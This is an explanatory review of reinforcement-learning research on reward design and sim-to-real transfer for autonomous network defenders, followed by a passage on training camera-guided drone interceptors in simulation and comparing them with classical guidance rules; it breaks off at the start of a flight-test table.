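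Returns from different rewards are in different units, so the researchers needed a common measure. Returns also miss some intrusions. The attacker and the defender move one after the other within each step, and the simulator calculates the reward only after both have moved. If the attacker takes a machine and the defender restores it within the same step, the reward is the same as if nothing had happened. An earlier paper, *Less is more?* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025), introduced a score that also checks the network between the two moves. The 2026 version of this ground truth score takes the larger of the two counts:

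score = max(machines compromised between the moves, machines compromised at the end)

If the attacker holds three machines just before the defender moves, and the defender then cleans one, the score for that step is still 3. Lower scores are better.

The test networks were chains of 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 machines. The attacker entered at a fixed point, attacked on 90% of steps and always succeeded. The defender could scan the network, restore a machine or, in the main tests, place a decoy. In some games the attacker moved first in every step, and in others the defender did. In a third version, which the researchers call random, the order alternated from step to step after a random start, so the attacker sometimes moved twice in a row. Bates and colleagues trained 25 defenders with PPO for each combination of reward, network size and order of play, and tested each for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.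 The study took about 1,478 processor days, including preliminary runs.

| Reward | Average machines compromised | Average in the worst 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive-negative | 2.00 | 2.16 |
| Sparse positive | 2.69 | 2.87 |
| Complex dense | 6.21 | 6.52 |
| Simple dense | 6.29 | 6.60 |
| Sparse negative | 10.29 | 10.90 |

The last column is the conditional value at risk, the average of only the worst cases. For a single defender tested for 1,000 episodes, it is the average of the worst 50. It is useful because a good overall average can hide occasional disasters. In Yawning Titan, the best two rewards did well on both measures.

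Sparse rewards had the clearest advantage on the network of 50 machines. When the attacker moved first, the best possible score was 0.9 compromised machines, because the attacker took a machine on 90% of steps before the defender could respond. All 25 defenders trained with each of the two best sparse rewards achieved this score. No defender trained with dense rewards did, and the average was 12.5 compromised machines with the simple dense reward and 10.1 with the complex one. When the defender moved first and could place decoys, 23 of the 25 defenders trained with the sparse-positive reward achieved a perfect score of 0.

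The alternating order was much harder. On 50 machines, even the sparse-positive defenders averaged 27 compromised machines and the sparse-positive-negative ones 18, compared with about 32 for both dense rewards. But the best run with each of the two sparse rewards scored 0.94, so a good policy exists and PPO usually failed to find it. DQN, an algorithm that learns to estimate the value of each action, was much better at finding it. In the alternating order, averaged over all network sizes, DQN scored 1.42 with the sparse-positive reward, compared with 6.91 for PPO.

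In these chains, a defender that keeps every machine clean also gets the best possible return under the simple dense reward, so a wrong goal does not explain why that reward failed. The difference must come from how the algorithms learn. Bates and colleagues ruled out one explanation, that defenders learn better from positive numbers than from penalties. On 10 machines, defenders trained with 0 for a clean network and −1 otherwise did about as well as those trained with the sparse positive reward. Defenders trained with a dense reward of 1 point for each clean machine did no better than those trained with the earlier dense rewards.

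The size of the returns may be part of the explanation. The version of PPO used here put a shared limit on changes to the policy and to the network that predicts the return. When returns are large, prediction errors use up most of that limit, and the policy hardly changes. Bates and colleagues saw this when they added constants to the sparse reward. Returns from the simple dense reward averaged between −490 and −1,030, so it may have caused the same problem, but they tested the repaired algorithm only on versions of the sparse reward. The size of the returns can't be the whole explanation, because DQN has no separate policy network and also did better on average with the sparse rewards, at 1.12 and 1.48 against 3.80 and 5.44.

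One exception was DQN with the defender moving first, where the simple dense reward scored 0.77, better than sparse positive-negative at 1.25 and sparse positive at 2.12. The evidence that sparse rewards make training more consistent is also mixed. Scores fluctuated far less during training with sparse rewards, but those rewards were also much smaller numbers. Sparse positive and simple dense were equal on a measure of differences between runs that corrects for scale.

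### Results from a more realistic network

Bates and colleagues repeated the comparison in MiniCAGE, a faster version of the CAGE 2 network with some bugs fixed, using only the B-line attacker. The dense reward here was CybORG's own. The sparse-positive reward gave 1 point when no machine was compromised and the attacker was still in the user subnet. The sparse-positive-negative reward also deducted 1 point when the attacker disrupted the operational server.

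| Result in MiniCAGE | Sparse positive | Sparse positive-negative | CybORG default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average machines compromised | 1.29 | 1.35 | 1.41 |
| Average in the worst 5% of cases | 3.11 | 2.93 | 2.02 |
| Disruptions of the operational server per episode | 0.28 | 2.56 | 0.03 |
| Restores per episode | 66 | 75 | 86 |

The sparse-positive reward was only slightly better than the default on average, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap (1.24 to 1.34 and 1.31 to 1.51). Its worst cases were clearly worse, and agents trained with it allowed about nine times as many disruptions as those trained with the default. Agents trained with the sparse-positive-negative reward allowed many more still, even though that reward specifically penalised disruptions.

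Defenders trained on the default reward let the attacker get administrator access to enterprise servers about 22 times per episode and to the operational server about 8 times, but they almost always restored the operational server before the attacker could disrupt it. Defenders trained on the sparse-positive reward mostly confined the attacker to laptops. The attacker got control of the operational server only 0.33 times per episode, but when it did, it usually went on to disrupt the factory. The sparse-positive reward is zero whether the attacker has one laptop or has stopped the factory, so once the network is compromised, the reward gives the defender no reason to protect the operational server first.

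Bates and colleagues argue that no real organisation could accept a defence that leaves the attacker next to its target. For a factory, though, nine times as many stoppages could easily be worse. The ground truth score can't be used to decide between these views because it also assumes how much each machine matters. It counts every machine as one, so a laptop is worth as much as the operational server. Measured by CybORG's default reward, the defenders trained on that reward had the better mean, at −1.37 per step for sparse positive against −0.99 for default, but the sparse-positive defenders had the better median, at −0.97 against −1.09. This suggests that the sparse-positive defenders usually did better even on the default measure, but that occasional disasters pulled down their mean.

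The defenders trained on the default reward also performed poorly. They averaged −0.99 per step, or about −99 over 100 steps, while the CAGE 2 winner lost only 16 points when Bates and colleagues retrained it in 2023 on a corrected version of the simulator. Most of the 99 points came from 86 Restores at 1 point each, and a defender that loses only 16 points can't be restoring nearly that often. The winner had a simplified choice of decoys, whereas the MiniCAGE defenders chose from the full list of actions and trained with PPO's default settings. The MiniCAGE comparison therefore shows what each reward produces without tuning, but a better-trained defender would behave very differently under the default reward.

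How the reward weighs Restores against laptops still affects where the defenders used Restore. Those trained on the default reward used 57 of their 86 Restores on enterprise hosts and only 16 on user hosts. The sparse-positive defenders used 63 of their 66 on user hosts. Bates and colleagues see this as evidence that sparse rewards can encourage sparing use of disruptive actions without penalising them. But 66 Restores in 100 steps would be intolerable for the people using those laptops. In Yawning Titan, when the attacker moved first, the sparse-positive defenders restored a machine on every step, while those trained on the complex dense reward did so on 81 of 100.

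Hicks and colleagues define the goal of network defence as minimising the attacker's disruption while maintaining normal operations for legitimate users. The sparse rewards and the ground truth score cover only the attacker's disruption. Maintaining normal operations requires either a penalty for actions such as Restore, which again has to be weighed against the harm the attacker does, or a separate limit on how often the defender may use them.

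### Starting from a clean network

Sparse rewards usually slow learning. A robot that gets a point only for leaving a maze may wander for millions of steps without getting one, and until it does, its rewards don't distinguish good moves from bad ones. The sparse-positive reward avoids this problem because each episode starts with a clean or nearly clean network, which is the state the defender is supposed to preserve. The defender can therefore earn points from the first few steps and lose them as soon as it makes a mistake.

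The sparse-negative reward has the opposite problem. On a chain of 50 machines, the attacker can take at most one machine per step, so it needs at least 50 steps to control them all. A defender that restores machines almost at random can prevent that, so nearly every policy gets the same return of 0 and PPO gets no signal about which actions were better. When the attacker moved first, the sparse-negative defenders averaged a return of 0.0, the best possible, while the attacker held 9.3 machines on average, more than half of the average network. The signal also weakens as the defender improves, because the attacker takes the whole network less often.

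Even the sparse-positive reward stops working well when clean networks are hard to reach. The clearest case is in *Less is more?*, where the defender moved first and had no decoys. The attacker took a machine at the end of nearly every step, so the defender could earn a point only on the 10% of steps when the attacker did nothing. On 50 machines, the sparse-positive defenders averaged 12.7 compromised machines, compared with 8.3 for the dense reward, though the sparse-positive reward still did better on 2 and 5 machines. The 2026 study found that part of this failure came from PPO's shared limit. With separate limits and some tuning, all 25 sparse-positive defenders found the best policy on 10 machines, where only 10 of 25 had before.

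Bates and colleagues recommend sparse rewards as the default for network defence, but they do not claim that these are better for every task, and they leave open how well the approach scales to real networks. Large organisations may rarely have a completely clean network. If each of 10,000 machines independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being infected at a given moment, all of them would be clean only about once in 22,000 moments, so the sparse-positive reward would almost always be zero. The designer could reward each clean subnet instead, but would then have to decide how much each subnet is worth.

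## Do network defenders trained in simulation work outside it?

Nearly all the scores reported so far come from simulators, usually the same one in which the defender trained. A defender that protects CybORG's simulated factory, for example, doesn't have to read real logs or wait for a laptop to restart. Few researchers have tested whether defenders trained this way also work on running machines. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, found only a handful of earlier studies that had trained and tested learned defenders on running machines, all on networks of fewer than ten hosts.

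### Where the gap comes from

Hicks and colleagues divide the sim-to-real gap in two. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the simulated network and the real one, including its machines, users and attackers. The modelling gap arises when designers turn a network into a decision problem with steps, observations, actions and rewards. Making the simulated machines more realistic closes only the virtualisation gap. A team could copy an office network exactly and still train the agent on observations it would never get in the real office.

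B-line and Meander, the scripted attackers in CAGE 2, illustrate the virtualisation gap. Real intruders aren't limited to two fixed routines, and Hicks and colleagues expect defenders trained against simple, predictable attackers to be brittle in use.

Their clearest modelling example is the "magic" observation, which contains information that no real monitoring tool could supply. A simulator stores whether the attacker controls each host, so a designer can copy this into the observation. A real tool reports that a process started or a login failed, and the defender has to work out whether an intruder was responsible. A policy trained on magic observations has never had to work this out. Designers can also make the opposite mistake and compress into one or two bits what a human analyst would read in full.

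Some researchers have restricted their agents to realistic observations. Dudman and Bull let TERLA use only the kind of alerts a real network could supply, though they tested it only in the CAGE 4 simulator. *Towards a High Fidelity Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents* (Oesch, Chaulagain and colleagues, 2024) introduced Cyberwheel, which has both a simulator and an emulator and builds its observations from existing detection tools. According to Hicks and colleagues, Cyberwheel's developers first tried to extend the CAGE 2 version of CybORG but gave up because of six problems, including a network layout that was hard to change and the lack of an emulator.

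Many simulators also differ from real networks in how they handle time. On a real network, programs, users and attackers all act at once, but these simulators make them take turns, and the order of the turns can change the results, as it did in Yawning Titan. The length of a step also affects how much weight the defender learns to give to future losses. With a discount factor of 0.99, a loss an hour away counts for about 30% of its size if the defender acts every 30 seconds, but for less than 0.1% if it acts every five seconds. Shortening the steps to make the defender react faster also makes it more short-sighted, unless the designer adjusts the discount factor too. Hicks and colleagues point to one simulator, R3ACE, in which events happen in continuous time, but its developers have demonstrated it only on a very small problem.

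### What the 66% figure measures

*FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) cites a 66% success rate for policies moved from simulation to emulation. The figure comes from *CybORG* (Standen, Lucas and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced the simulator of the same name. Those policies controlled attackers, and the test included no defender.

Standen and colleagues defined every action in the original CybORG twice, once for its simulator and once for its emulator, which ran real commands on virtual machines in Amazon's cloud. Their test network had three hosts: the attacker's own machine, a gateway and a Windows server. The attacking agent had to take full control of the server, which required at least seven steps. It could scan for machines, guess passwords, exploit the Windows flaw EternalBlue, and route its attack through a machine it already controlled.

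Standen and colleagues trained 21 of these agents in the simulator and ran each one ten times in the emulator, where the agents attacked with Metasploit, a widely used hacking toolkit. The agents succeeded in 139 of the 210 runs, or 66%. Almost half of them succeeded every time, and four never did. In one failed run, the agent didn't route its attack around the firewall. Standen and colleagues think it had probably learned to rely on a quirk of the simulator's observations that was missing in the emulator.

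The average is therefore a poor guide to any single agent. A team with access to the emulator could have tested all 21 agents and kept the ones that always worked. Some failures may also have had little to do with the change of environment. Training ended as soon as an agent reached the server within ten steps, so an agent could have finished training after one lucky run.

The figure is even weaker evidence about defenders, because these attackers had a fixed target, a short route to it, no opponent and no staff to disrupt. Outside researchers could not easily run the equivalent test for defenders because CybORG's emulator was closed source, as Vyas, Hannay and colleagues (2023) noted in *Automated Cyber Defence*.

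### Two hours on 37 virtual machines

Nyberg and colleagues tested defenders on a larger network than in any earlier study they found. They used Crate, a Swedish Defence Research Agency facility that builds networks of virtual machines for security exercises. Their network, ADS-24, has 37 machines and belongs to an organisation that tracks maintenance, buys spare parts and stores salaries. Simulated staff exchange emails, open files and use remote desktops. Occasionally, a simulated administrator logs in to other machines and runs commands, much as an intruder would.

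The attacker was Lore, an automated tool that runs real attacks. It started each session in control of a log server that the defender could not observe or act on. In its "Guided" setting, Lore takes the fastest path to the payroll server. In its "Exploratory" setting, it has more actions available and chooses its targets more randomly. Each session lasted two hours, about as long as Lore takes to reach its goals without interference.

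Nyberg and colleagues trained the defenders in the MAL Simulator, named after the Meta Attack Language. A model in this language lists each asset in a network, the attack steps possible against it, and which steps make others possible. For instance, eavesdropping on a network can lead to reading the data sent across it. The simulated attacker moves along these links. The agents trained for two million steps, with variations in the attacker, its entry point and the layout of the network. Their policy was a graph neural network that takes each asset's type and connections as input, but not its name.

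In the simulator, the defender sees the attack steps directly. In ADS-24, it relied on Wazuh, a real monitoring tool, and Nyberg and colleagues wrote rules that translated Wazuh's alerts into attack steps. They preferred false alarms to missed attacks, so most alerts counted as an attack step regardless of their cause. With no attacker present, each attack step was falsely reported in 1.7% of time steps on average, and in 3.3% when the simulated staff were at work. They therefore trained two versions of the agent, one with perfect alerts and the other with 1% false alarms and 1% missed steps.

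Every 30 seconds, the defender could switch off a machine, block its traffic to other subnets, or wait. The people who designed the network's functions had rated each type of machine from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability. At each time step, the penalty for a machine under the attacker's control is the sum of its confidentiality and integrity ratings. The penalty for a machine that the defender has switched off is its availability rating, and the penalty for a blocked machine is half of that. For an office computer, these penalties are 7, 5 and 2.5.

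The baselines for the learned agents were a hand-written policy, which acts against any machine that shows an attack step, and doing nothing. Five people with log-analysis experience also defended the network for one session each. They watched the alerts on Wazuh's dashboard and used a web form to send the same two commands as the agents. Three faced the Guided attacker and two faced the Exploratory one, always with simulated staff present. The table gives average total costs, so lower is better.

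| Defender | Guided, no staff | Guided, with staff | Exploratory, no staff | Exploratory, with staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2,904 | 2,883 | 11,020 | 10,875 |
| Hand-written policy | 4,721 | 9,525 | 11,586 | 12,157 |
| Learned, perfect alerts | 6,307 | 13,205 | 12,422 | 14,270 |
| Learned, noisy alerts | 3,214 | 5,812 | 7,779 | 8,597 |
| People | – | 2,956 | – | 2,875 |

In all four settings, the agent trained on noisy alerts beat the basic hand-written policy, which in turn beat the agent trained on perfect alerts. Adding errors during training is a simple form of domain randomisation. The agent trained on perfect alerts had never seen a false alarm, so it treated each one as an attack. It waited on 85% of its turns, compared with 94% for the agent trained on noisy alerts.

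The agent trained on perfect alerts was good at stopping the attacker. In the Exploratory sessions with staff, the attack itself led to a penalty of 1,815 under this agent and 1,806 under the people. But the agent's shutdowns and blocks added another 12,456, compared with 1,069 for the people's. Switching off one office computer for a full two-hour session (240 time steps) carries a penalty of 1,200, so the agent caused about as much disruption as switching off ten computers for the whole session, while the people caused less than one computer's worth.

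Against the Guided attacker, the presence of staff raised the costs of the three active policies by 80% to 109%, mostly because false alarms led to unnecessary defensive actions. The cost of the attack also rose for the hand-written policy and the agent trained on perfect alerts, possibly because Lore had more time to act while these two defenders dealt with false alarms.

Doing nothing had the lowest cost of any automated policy against the Guided attacker, which takes over few valuable machines. The three people did no better on average, although one finished with a cost of 2,372. People did clearly better against the Exploratory attacker, with an average cost about a third of the best agent's. That agent's results also varied widely, with an average cost of 8,597 and a standard deviation of 4,745, and in some sessions it let Lore into the office computers.

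These rankings depend on how heavily the ratings weigh attacks against disruptions, the same problem designers face when they set rewards. Based on the published averages with staff present, attacks would have to count about 3.4 times as much for the agent trained on noisy alerts to beat doing nothing against the Guided attacker. Against the Exploratory attacker, it would still beat doing nothing if attacks counted a quarter less.

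The comparison with people uses only five sessions, and the people may have had better information than the agents, since the dashboard showed them the alerts themselves and the agents received only the translated attack steps. Lore's pace also suited people, because it takes about two hours, whereas the argument for autonomous defence depends on intruders moving in minutes or seconds. The hand-written policy was a weak baseline because it never ignores an alert. The rules that won CAGE 4 specified which alerts to ignore, and Nyberg and colleagues did not test anything comparable.

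Their agents did cope with changes to the network. Before each session, the researchers removed a random selection of three servers, and this had no significant effect on any agent's results. However, the Guided attacker did not target those servers.

### What went wrong on the way

Nyberg and colleagues also published a list of mishaps, several of which show how a simulator can hide a problem. In the first version of the blocking command, a blocked machine could no longer send alerts to the monitoring server, so the defender could not monitor any machine it isolated. The simulated staff could originally turn computers on, as real staff can, and they kept restarting machines the defender had switched off. Some commands never ran because Wazuh's queues were full, but the agent's records listed them as successful.

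Other faults came from the translation between the network and the decision problem. Because of a mistake in the rules, the agents never observed one attack step, an attempt to reach another subnet. The log server where Lore started lacked the monitoring software it was supposed to have, and nobody noticed during the evaluation. A good defender can shut the attacker out completely in the MAL Simulator, but this was impossible in ADS-24 because Lore could always keep scanning from the log server.

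Lore malfunctioned for several rounds, and the researchers thought the defenders were blocking its attacks. They discovered the problem only when they compared the defenders with the policy that does nothing. After that, they began each day by running Lore with no defender to check that its attacks still worked.

### Training on running machines

Du and Kiekintveld avoid the transfer problem by training the defender on running machines from the start. Their test network, which they describe as operational, is an emulation with real software, simulated staff and scripted attackers. It has eight hosts, including two public web servers, a database and three office computers. Every five seconds, the defender can isolate or reboot a host, increase its logging, set up a decoy or do nothing, so an episode of 100 steps takes about eight minutes.

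Because steps on running machines are so slow, FOE-Dreamer uses eight copies of the network in parallel and learns a world model, a neural network that predicts the next observation and reward after each action. Training repeats a cycle:

1. The current policy defends each of the eight copies for one episode.
2. The world model learns from the recorded episodes.
3. Starting from recorded situations, the world model predicts what would follow if the policy kept choosing actions.
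4. The policy learns from these predicted outcomes.

The agent therefore still learns mostly in simulation, but the simulation is built from data recorded on running machines and corrected with new data in each cycle.

An ordinary world model would not easily separate the effects of the defender, the staff and the attacker. For example, an administrator's routine health check produces a port scan that looks like an intruder's. If alerts rise as the defender isolates a host, the model may wrongly attribute the rise to the isolation. FOE-Dreamer splits the model's internal state into a part that depends on the defender's actions and a part for background activity. The split worked roughly as intended. A simple statistical model could explain 72% to 79% of the variation in staff activity from the background part, but only 14% to 18% from the action-dependent part.

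A separate network summarises the attacker's recent behaviour. During training, it learns to predict the attacker's next action and target, using the attacker's own records as the correct answers. After training, it needs only what the defender can observe.

Du and Kiekintveld trained each method five times, each time for three days on one graphics processor. They used two scripted attackers, an Avoidant one that abandons a host at the first sign of a decoy and an Enticed one that tolerates suspicious signs if the target looks valuable. The comparison methods, Rainbow and IQN, are related to DQN and have no world model. The table gives the average loss per episode, so lower is better.

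| Defender | Avoidant | Enticed |
|---|---|---|
| FOE-Dreamer | 48 | 38 |
| FOE-Dreamer without the split | 62 | 48 |
| FOE-Dreamer without the split or the attacker network | 78 | 58 |
| Rainbow | 102 | 76 |
| IQN | 118 | 84 |
| Hand-written rules | 138 | 88 |
| Random actions | 152 | 242 |
| No defence | 178 | 285 |

FOE-Dreamer's losses were about half of Rainbow's. The plain world model, without the split or the attacker network, accounts for a reduction of about a quarter. The rest of the reduction came with those two parts, one of which learned from records of the attacker's true actions. Rainbow and IQN did not receive these records, and an organisation could get them only by staging attacks on copies of its own network.

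The experiment shows that three days of training on an emulated network can produce a useful policy. It doesn't show that this works better than transfer, because it didn't include a defender trained in a simulator and then moved to the same machines. The amount of experience also wasn't especially small. Eight copies running for three days could provide up to about 415,000 steps, not far below the 500,000 that PPO used to learn CAGE 2 in simulation, although resets and learning time would have reduced the total.

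Training on running machines exposed the policy to real delays. Isolating a host took less than a second and rebooting one took two to six seconds, and the policy learned to prefer isolation when the two were otherwise equally good. The policy also had recurring weaknesses. Against the Avoidant attacker, it sometimes alternated between isolating and rebooting a host before it had identified the attacker. Against the Enticed attacker, it sometimes used up its decoys in the first third of the episode.

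FOE-Dreamer faced the same two attackers in testing as in training, so its results don't show how well it would defend against unfamiliar attackers or ones that adapt. Du and Kiekintveld leave larger networks and production networks to future work and warn that training on a production network might take longer than three days.

Simulation and emulation can also be combined. Du and Kiekintveld describe CSLE, a platform on which researchers measure how emulated machines behave, build a simulation from those measurements, train a policy in it, and test the policy on the emulated machines. Nyberg and colleagues suggest training in a simulator first, then adjusting the policy with data from the real network. The main question for either method would be how much emulated or real data it needs.

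### Britain's ARCD programme

The Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD) programme tried to move agents towards real military systems. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) funded it for four years, until March 2025. Frazer-Nash, the consultancy that led the agents' development, reports more than 100 tasks and over £20 million of research in its *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* (2025).

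The programme built environments at several levels of realism, from Yawning Titan, the most abstract, through PrimAITE, a more detailed simulator, to PalisAIDE, the most realistic. One aim was to train an agent in PrimAITE and then run it in PalisAIDE. Hicks and colleagues call PalisAIDE a real system, but the newsletter describes it as a virtual range hosted on Microsoft's Azure cloud, which makes it closer to ADS-24 than to a network that people depend on.

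QinetiQ's *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps* (2025) describes moving the best agent from PrimAITE to PalisAIDE and testing it there. QinetiQ, a defence company, evaluated the agents independently of their developers. It measured how well the network's users could complete their missions with no attack and no defender, then with attacks. It also ran the defender without any attack to see whether the agent itself did harm. This check is valuable because the agents in ADS-24 caused so much unnecessary disruption.

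QinetiQ found sim-to-real gaps in how the two environments were configured, and concluded that more varied training could make the agents more robust. It gave no scores, so its account doesn't show how much of the agent's performance was retained after the move. Hicks and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Short, who reported some success but also a significant engineering challenge.

Another ARCD agent, VIRA, did run on physical equipment. *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence* (Miles, Farmer and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a system meant to give first aid to a network until experts arrive. Its developers installed it on a testbed with sensors, a robot, servers and laptops, then launched a real attack. VIRA blocked the attacker's connection to an infected machine, then its scan of the network, and then its attempt to guess passwords. In the first and last cases,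 VIRA dismissed an alert before acting. Miles and colleagues judged all three responses suitable and comparable to a human defender's. The test shows that a learned policy can control real equipment, but three responses to one attack are too few to show how reliable it is.

Miles and colleagues also acknowledge that most of the programme's research had taken place in simulators, and that the largest network its trained agents had defended had about twenty nodes. Real networks can have hundreds or thousands.

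By early 2025 the programme was moving two agents to more realistic equipment. The newsletter reports that VIRA's developers had begun field trials on a Dstl drone system, where the agent's responses worked with the drone's systems. A second team was installing a group of cooperating defenders on a replica of a Royal Navy ship's control system. In a simulator, these defenders had won more than 95% of the time even when a quarter of the alerts were missing, and they could still learn successful policies when half their actions failed. The newsletter gives no results from the replica.

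Another project, CAESAR, started from the tools that security teams already use (Frazer-Nash, 2024). It combines a simulator with an emulator in which the defender acts through security software from Elastic and the attacker uses Cobalt Strike, a commercial hacking tool. This narrows the modelling gap, because the agent can choose only actions that the real tools can carry out. The Frazer-Nash newsletter also announced an exercise in which human attackers would test an agent that works through these tools.

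None of these studies or ARCD publications reports a reinforcement-learning defender in use on a live production network. Nyberg and colleagues consider their own approach far from practical for a real organisation, mainly because it is sensitive to false alarms. QinetiQ wants agreed standards for accepting such agents, and better ways for them to work with human operators, before the armed forces deploy any. Measuring success would also be harder on a live network. In ADS-24, Lore kept a log of every machine it had taken over, which the researchers used to calculate the cost of each attack. Real intruders leave no such log, so an organisation may never learn whether a machine that its defender shut down had been infected.

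## How is an agent trained to intercept a drone, and does it work in real flight?

Learned interceptors have been tested more extensively outside simulation than learned network defenders. At least three research groups have flown them, but the flights were few and the targets were either slow or confined to a small indoor space. Van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko ran the main outdoor tests, reported in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*. They trained a neural network in simulation to use a single camera to steer a small winged aircraft at another one, and compared it with the classical guidance rules it would replace.

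### Two rules for catching a moving target

Pure pursuit aims the interceptor at the target's current position, while proportional navigation leads it to a meeting point ahead of the target. If the line of sight from the interceptor to the target keeps the same direction while the distance shrinks, the two aircraft will collide, so proportional navigation turns the interceptor only to stop that line from rotating.

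In this sketch, the target starts at T and flies to the right, the interceptor starts at I, and they meet at X.

```
Pure pursuit                    Proportional navigation

T ----------------> X           T -------------> X
              _.-'                             /
          _.-'                               /
       .-'                                 /
     .'                                  /
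   /                                   /
  /                                  /
|                                  /
I                               I
```

If a target starts 100 metres away and crosses at 10 metres per second, an interceptor flying at 20 metres per second catches it in 6.7 seconds by pure pursuit, or 5.8 seconds by aiming ahead and flying straight. At 12 metres per second, the times are 27 and 15 seconds. Aiming ahead therefore saves the most time when the interceptor is only slightly faster than its target.

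Aiming ahead of the target is harder with a camera fixed to the aircraft's nose. As the interceptor turns towards the meeting point, the target drifts to the edge of the picture and may leave it. Missiles that use proportional navigation avoid this problem with a seeker that swivels to follow the target. Pure pursuit points the nose at the target, which keeps the target near the centre of the picture.

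### What a learned policy might add

Each classical rule reacts to a single input, either the target's direction or how fast that direction is changing. Van Hamersveld and colleagues instead gave their policy the target's estimated position and velocity, the uncertainty of those estimates, the time since the camera last detected the target, and the interceptor's own motion, along with snapshots from the past second. The policy controlled the throttle and control surfaces directly, without an autopilot. In principle, it could learn to aim ahead of a target that was clearly in view and to fly more cautiously when the camera kept losing the target.

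The policy relied on a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving objects, to estimate where the target was when the camera lost it. The filter predicted the target's motion and corrected the prediction whenever the camera detected the target again. Van Hamersveld and colleagues first tried training on the raw detections, but the policy never learned to intercept reliably. They also gave the filter's estimates to the classical rules, so any advantage of the learned policy had to come from how it flew.

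### Rewards that conflict

The reward had three purposes:

| Purpose | Rewards | Penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Interception | Getting closer; reaching the target, with a larger bonus for doing so sooner | None |
| Keeping the target in view | Holding it near the centre of the picture | Time since the last detection |
| Stable flight | None | Fast rotation, abrupt control movements and flying close to a stall |

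The first two purposes conflict when the interceptor should aim ahead of the target. Keeping the target centred in the image favours a tail chase, as in pure pursuit, even when a shorter path exists. Van Hamersveld and colleagues therefore gave centring less weight than getting closer. But they penalised losing sight of the target heavily enough that an interceptor would lose reward if it flew too long without seeing it, even while closing in. They acknowledge that these incentives made the policy more robust to a poor camera but worse at intercepting.

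Speed caused a similar conflict between intercepting the target quickly and keeping it in view. Every policy the researchers trained went to full throttle immediately. This one learned to slow down after losing sight of the target for a while, but only after they reduced the reward for quick interceptions and increased the reward for keeping the target in view.

Stable flight conflicts with the other two purposes, because following a swerving target requires hard turns. A winged aircraft can also stall, losing lift because its wings meet the air at too steep an angle. At first, the researchers ended an episode whenever the angle became too steep, but this cut many episodes short without teaching the policy how to avoid stalls. They settled on a penalty that starts at a warning angle and grows as the aircraft approaches the limit. Smaller angles are not penalised, since the wings need some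 angle to produce lift.

The reward for getting closer has a cap, so the interceptor gains nothing extra from a reckless dive. Without the cap, this reward would be close to the potential-based shaping described earlier, in which rewards for approaching and penalties for retreating cancel out. The cap upsets that balance because a fast retreat can lose less reward than a slow return earns, so the designers have to rely on the interception bonus to make circling unattractive.

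The right collision penalty also depends on the task. Gavin and Bronz (2026), in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated team of quadcopters to catch a drone in nets. A pursuer has to fly very close to the target without hitting it to use its net, so they applied only a mild penalty for touching the target and let the episode continue. But a mild penalty for collisions between pursuers made the team slower to learn to spread out, so they replaced it with a large one and ended the episode when pursuers collided.

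### Varying the simulator and raising the difficulty

A flight simulator needs a value for every property of the aircraft, such as its weight and the lift its wings produce. Van Hamersveld and colleagues estimated these values from three flights, and the resulting model fitted the measurements only roughly. They chose to make the policy tolerate the model's errors rather than perfect the model.

The agent was trained with domain randomisation. In each episode, the simulator drew slightly different values for the aircraft's properties, so a policy that depended on one exact value would do badly on average. The simulator also varied the wind, target size, control timing and camera faults, and widened the range of most of these variations as training went on.

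The way the simulation varied also affected the policy. At first, the simulated camera missed the target at random from one frame to the next, and the filter easily bridged these short gaps. When the researchers grouped the missed frames into longer outages, the filter's estimates became less reliable and the policy learned to fly more conservatively. They suspect that so much variation reduced the policy's performance, and they aren't sure all of it was necessary.

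A new policy would almost never catch a distant, swerving target in the wind, so it would get little useful feedback from trying. The researchers therefore used a curriculum of ten increasingly difficult stages. In the first, the target was close and almost stationary, and the policy's success rate rose from about 30% to nearly 95%. Later stages added faster and accelerating targets, stronger wind and a less reliable camera. The policy moved on once it intercepted a set share of targets, and each new stage started from the best version so far, which was not always the latest. The policy never got past the ninth stage.

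### The policy against the classical rules

Van Hamersveld and colleagues tested the policy and both rules in simulated engagements from the first nine stages. All three were nearly perfect in the first stage, and all got worse as the stages became harder. Overall, the policy did best. The researchers then took the conditions of a middle stage and changed one thing at a time. These are some of the interception rates:

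| Condition | Learned policy | Pure pursuit |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly accelerating target | 78% | 62% |
| Interceptor approaches at 45° to a tail chase | 47.2% | 29.2% |
| Head-on approach | 57.6% | 34.0% |
| Fast, steady target | 70.2% | 91.8% |

Proportional navigation succeeded only 54% of the time against the accelerating target, but it did about as well as the policy in head-on approaches and slightly better at 45°. The policy was trained mainly on approaches from behind, where it succeeded 83.3% of the time.

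The policy lost most clearly to pure pursuit against a steady target flying at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). Most targets in training had been slower, and the policy sometimes ran out of time. Pure pursuit benefits from the target's higher speed because the interceptor settles in behind, where the two aircraft move at similar speeds and it can make precise final corrections.

This defeat matters because Russia's newer strike drones fly more than three times as fast as that target. The test interceptor could reach about 144 km/h, twice the speed of its fastest target in this comparison, and interceptors over Ukraine often lack that advantage. Training on faster targets might remove the weakness, but these results don't show that it would.

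Each accelerating target in the simulation kept the same acceleration throughout, which is the kind of motion the filter assumes, and did not react to the interceptor. These targets were therefore easier than the word "manoeuvring" suggests, and the policy's lead over the rules is weak evidence of how it would perform against a target that dodged.

The researchers also repeated the tests with a perfect wide-angle camera. All three controllers improved, and the policy remained the best. But in the hardest stages, proportional navigation with the perfect camera did slightly better than the policy with the ordinary one. In those conditions, improving the camera and its detection software might help as much as replacing the guidance rule.

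The comparison somewhat favored the learned policy. The researchers trained more than 120 policies and reported the one that flew successfully, but they tuned the autopilot for the classical rules by hand. A better-tuned autopilot might have narrowed the gap.

### Twenty engagements in the air

The first flight tests were hard to interpret because a miss could have been caused by either the policy or the software that detected the target. To separate the two, the researchers added a virtual target to the camera data, which the real aircraft could chase with no gaps in detection. After these tests, they used a second aircraft as the target.

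| Target | Engagements | Interceptions |
|---|---|---|
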